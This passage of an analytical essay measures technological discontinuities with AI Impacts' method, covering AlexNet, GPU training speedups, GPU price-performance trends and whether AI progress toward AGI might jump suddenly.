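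A good filter would weight reuse more heavily than popularity. A screenshot can spread because it is funny, but people generally keep using code only if it is useful to them. When kaiokendev posted his method for lengthening LLaMA's context window, other hobbyists soon tried it on their own models, and some improved it. Anyone who followed those projects could have seen that the method worked for people other than him.

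## How sudden the advances were when measured

An advance can surprise forecasters without being sudden if they were following something else. Measuring how sudden it was requires comparing it with the earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, makes this comparison for dozens of technologies in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last major revision 2020). The report calls a jump above the trend a discontinuity and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate.

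### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps. A researcher first decides whether earlier progress was linear, adding the same amount each year, or exponential, growing by the same percentage. The researcher then calculates the average rate of progress, works out how long the new result would have taken at that rate, and subtracts the time that actually passed. For linear and exponential trends, the size of the jump in years is

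$$D=\frac{y_1-y_0}{r}-\Delta t\qquad\text{and}\qquad D=\frac{\ln(y_1/y_0)}{\ln g}-\Delta t$$

where *y*₀ is the last earlier result, *y*₁ is the new one and Δ*t* is the number of years between them. The trend adds *r* a year if it is linear and multiplies by *g* a year if it is exponential. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

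AI Impacts measures a jump as the years of expected progress made at once, minus the years since the previous advance. A technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once therefore shows no jump. AI Impacts records jumps of at least ten years and calls those of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend, because when earlier results are few or scattered, a new one can fall far from the trend line without being remarkable.

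### AlexNet

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies this method to the 2012 contest. The best program's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet's was 16.4%, while every other team in 2012 still got at least a quarter of the images wrong. The size of the jump depends on how one expresses the error:

| Measure | Change from 2010 to 2011 | Change from 2011 to AlexNet | Jump |
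|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Down 2.4 points | Down 9.4 points | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | Error down 9% | Error down 36% | 4 years |
| Images per error | From 3.5 to 3.9 | From 3.9 to 6.1 | 6 years |

AI Impacts considers the second and third measures more natural, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. All three jumps are below the ten-year threshold.

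However, the earlier trend consists of only two results, the fewest the method accepts. If the 2011 winner had scored 27% instead of 25.8%, the three jumps would have been about 8, 10 and 14 years, putting AlexNet over the threshold on two of the three measures. The study therefore gives no sign of a large jump, but it is weak evidence against a moderate one.

### How common large jumps have been

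AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. It found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them large. Many appeared in patchy historical data, and only 14 of the large ones, produced by ten events, clearly departed from an established trend.

These counts probably exaggerate how often technology jumps, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. It collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. It then picked cases that looked promising and had usable data. Twelve of the 38 trends contained a clear large jump, and AI Impacts treats that share, 32%, as a loose upper limit for technology in general. However, some of the trends cover only short periods, and AI Impacts may have missed other jumps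 in them.

Progress in computing and communications looks fairly smooth in this collection. The ratings of the best chess programs had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. A standard measure of telecommunications, capacity multiplied by distance, had none between 1840 and 2015, even though optical fiber arrived in that period. Corning made the fiber from a glass it had developed for other reasons, so a technology can evidently take over a new use without a visible jump in performance.

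### Large jumps from other markets

Judging roughly from AI Impacts' descriptions, most of the ten events came from people pursuing the goal itself or something close to it. Examples include an Egyptian pyramid, a very long bridge, a German gun that could shell Paris from 75 miles away, and nuclear weapons. AI Impacts did not sort the events by who had paid for the technology.

The clearest exception is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. The plane was a modified bomber, so military spending had funded much of its development. Until then, ships had held the Atlantic speed record, and they were getting faster only gradually. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but not far. Planes became much faster over the next 16 years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one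 could fly about 1,600 miles. The record then rose about fourfold with a single flight. For military cargo, AI Impacts estimates that the jump equalled 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

A weaker candidate is the second transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1866 by the *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship designed to carry passengers to the Far East. But a cable laid without the *Great Eastern* had worked briefly in 1858, so AI Impacts doubts that the ship was essential.

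None of the ten events grew out of a consumer market like games. There are few events and the cases were chosen for other reasons, so this is weak evidence about how often such markets cause jumps.

### The jump in training speed

The graphics card's effect on training speed looks larger than its effect on AlexNet's score. CPU performance had been growing about 1.4 times a year, and in 2009 Raina and colleagues trained single layers 12 to 72 times as fast on a gaming card as on a CPU. In years of CPU progress, that is

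$$\frac{\ln 12}{\ln 1.4}\approx7.4\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{\ln 72}{\ln 1.4}\approx12.7$$

Both chips were on sale at the time, so there is no waiting time to subtract. At this rate, ten years of progress is a 29-fold gain, and only the larger layers gained more than that. The figures are upper estimates, because a few researchers had already trained networks somewhat faster on graphics cards in 2005 and 2006.

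The same paper also covers sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks. The card ran this method only 5 to 15 times as fast, equal to about 5 to 8 years of progress.

Researchers at Intel measured a much smaller speedup with the same model of card, the GTX 280. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010), they ran 14 kinds of calculation on the card and on a quad-core Intel processor, using well-tuned code for both. The card was 2.5 times as fast on average. It was almost 15 times as fast at detecting collisions between objects, but slower than the processor at sorting.

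| Comparison | Advantage of the graphics card | Years of CPU progress |
|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues, largest layer | 72.6 times | 12.7 |
| Raina and colleagues, smallest layer | 12.9 times | 7.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, matrix multiplication | 3.9 times | 4.0 |
| Lee and colleagues, average of 14 calculations | 2.5 times | 2.7 |

Part of the difference arises because Raina and colleagues used an older, dual-core CPU. Lee and colleagues also blame studies that compare carefully tuned GPU code with ordinary CPU code. Raina and colleagues did use a fast CPU library, but it seems to have performed poorly on large layers.

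The training method takes about ten operations per weight for each example, so a million examples on the 45-million-weight layer need about 450 trillion operations. The card therefore ran at about 260 GFLOPS and the CPU at 3.6. Intel's quad-core chip reached 94 GFLOPS on matrix multiplication. If a dual-core chip could reach half that, the card's advantage would shrink from 72 times to between five and six times, which is equivalent to about five years of progress.

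Intel had an interest in the result because it sold CPUs and had no fast graphics chip. The blogger mrb called the comparison "seriously flawed" because it set a two-year-old graphics card against a recent CPU. If graphics cards had improved by 1.7 times a year since the GTX 280, a new one would have been about seven times as fast as the CPU, a lead equal to about six years of progress. But Lee and colleagues also left out the time it takes to move data to the card, which made the card look better.

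Four to six years is a more realistic figure than 13 for comparing the chips alone, though a researcher who had to use the software of 2009 did get the larger gain.

### Why the measures disagree

Error usually falls much more slowly than computation grows. Suppose the error rate is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.1. Training with 72 times as much computation would then cut the error by only about 35%. A jump in computing speed equal to many years of normal progress can therefore look modest in a contest score.

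The number of years also depends on how fast the trend was moving before, so the same gain looks larger against a slow trend than a fast one. The shape of the curve can matter too. AI Impacts puts the *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of its time if ships were growing exponentially. But naval ships had been growing faster and faster, and extending that curve reduces the jump to between 11 and 13 years.

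A technology's technical performance can also jump without a clear improvement in value for money. According to AI Impacts, nuclear weapons increased explosive power per unit of weight by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, but they were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. Graphics cards were unusual because they were both fast and cheap.

### The long-run price of computation

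Graphics chip prices provide a much longer record than image-recognition contests. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimates that the price of a given computing speed fell tenfold in about 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit, and 5 years for the combined multiply-and-add operations that neural networks use. Epoch AI studied the launch prices of 470 graphics chips from 2006 to 2021 and found that the price of 32-bit arithmetic fell faster than AI Impacts had estimated.

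| Source and type of chip | Period | Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 32-bit | 2011–2020 | 15% | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit multiply-and-add | 2015–2020 | 58% | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, datacenter chips, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, datacenter chips, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
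| Epoch AI, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The first and third rows differ partly because AI Impacts tracked the cheapest cards at their current retail prices. Those prices rose in 2017, when people bought many cards to mine cryptocurrency. Markets outside AI can therefore raise the price of computation for AI researchers as well as lower it.

Epoch AI cites a long-run growth rate for CPUs of about 35% a year, slightly higher than its own figure for graphics chips. This suggests that AI got a one-time gain from switching to graphics chips, after which the cost of computation fell at roughly the old pace. But the data don't show the gain itself, because Epoch AI excluded chips from before 2006, when graphics chips were pulling ahead of CPUs. It could not verify the speeds of those earlier chips and doubted that they were comparable with later ones.

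Since 2006 the trend has had flat spells and steps, but no clear jump equal to ten years of progress at the usual rate. Based on launch prices, the lowest price of 32-bit computation barely fell from 2009 to 2011, or from 2017 to early 2020. The closest thing to such a jump came in 2016 and 2017, when Nvidia added 16-bit circuits and then Tensor Cores to its datacenter chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that these additions raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. At the rate of improvement in Epoch AI's study, about 35% a year, a tenfold gain in speed takes just under eight years. Nvidia was already designing chips for AI when it made these additions, so this step did not come from the games market.

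The latest gains were also uneven. According to Epoch AI, AI chips sold in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2023, and chips sold in 2025 offered 91% more than those sold in 2024. At a growth rate of 33% a year, the second gain would have taken 2.3 years instead of one, so the jump was only 1.3 years.

### What this implies for future AI

Some people expect AI to make a sudden leap on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments for this convincing, mainly because large jumps are so rare in other technologies, but it calls the question open. When it was written, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. After finding many more, AI Impacts wrote that jumps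 were more common than it had thought, though still not that common.

One argument for a leap is that steady technical progress can cross a threshold, as when a boat becomes good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that people will pay more to cross a valuable threshold, which offsets much of the gain. If a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets passed 500 meters per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so its value for money would hardly jump.

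This reply assumes that those who benefit from crossing the threshold also pay to reach it. But gamers had already paid for the development of graphics cards. One of the better reasons for expecting smooth progress therefore doesn't apply when outside markets fund the development.

AI Impacts also considered whether much more hardware could produce a leap. It argued that developers would already be using as much hardware as they could unless the chance to use more appeared suddenly, which it knew of no reason to expect. CUDA gave developers such a chance on a small scale.

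Competition for records may keep sudden advances from showing up in benchmark scores. Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that researchers often stop improving a system once it beats the record. His example is batch normalization, which keeps the numbers passing between a network's layers within a steady range. Removing it would badly hurt later networks, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. AlexNet is a counterexample because it beat the previous record by more than nine percentage points.

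Greenblatt concludes that smooth scores are a poor guide to future periods when researchers have different incentives. A reader replied that competition adds points to the curve but doesn't make a jump just before AGI much less likely. Another reader thought AI was already maturing, so a jump would need some other sudden change, such as companies spending far more on it.

Progress can also speed up without a jump. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, includes a capability index that combines many tests. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. If 6 points a year was the old trend, two years at the new rate put AI about 2.7 years ahead of it, although no single model made a large jump. But AI Impacts found sharp changes of pace in 15 of its trends, and in 14 of those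 at least one change coincided with a jump.

With progress at 49% a year, a ten-year jump in the cost of computation would now require a 54-fold improvement. The best chip in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, offers about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average chip sold in late 2025, or about two and a half years of progress. That figure overstates what a buyer would gain, because it uses Google's cost without any profit margin. This limit applies only to hardware, and a new source of data or a new technique could still produce a jump on some other measure.

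A large jump can also be predictable. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile raised the top speed of an attack across the Atlantic to about 10,000 knots, which was roughly 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts points out that an unpowered missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to get across, far faster than any plane of the time. Anyone who followed rockets could have predicted that the record would jump as soon as a missile had the range. The equivalent in AI would be a resource that is already far ahead in one respect but lacks something researchers need, as graphics chips did before CUDA.
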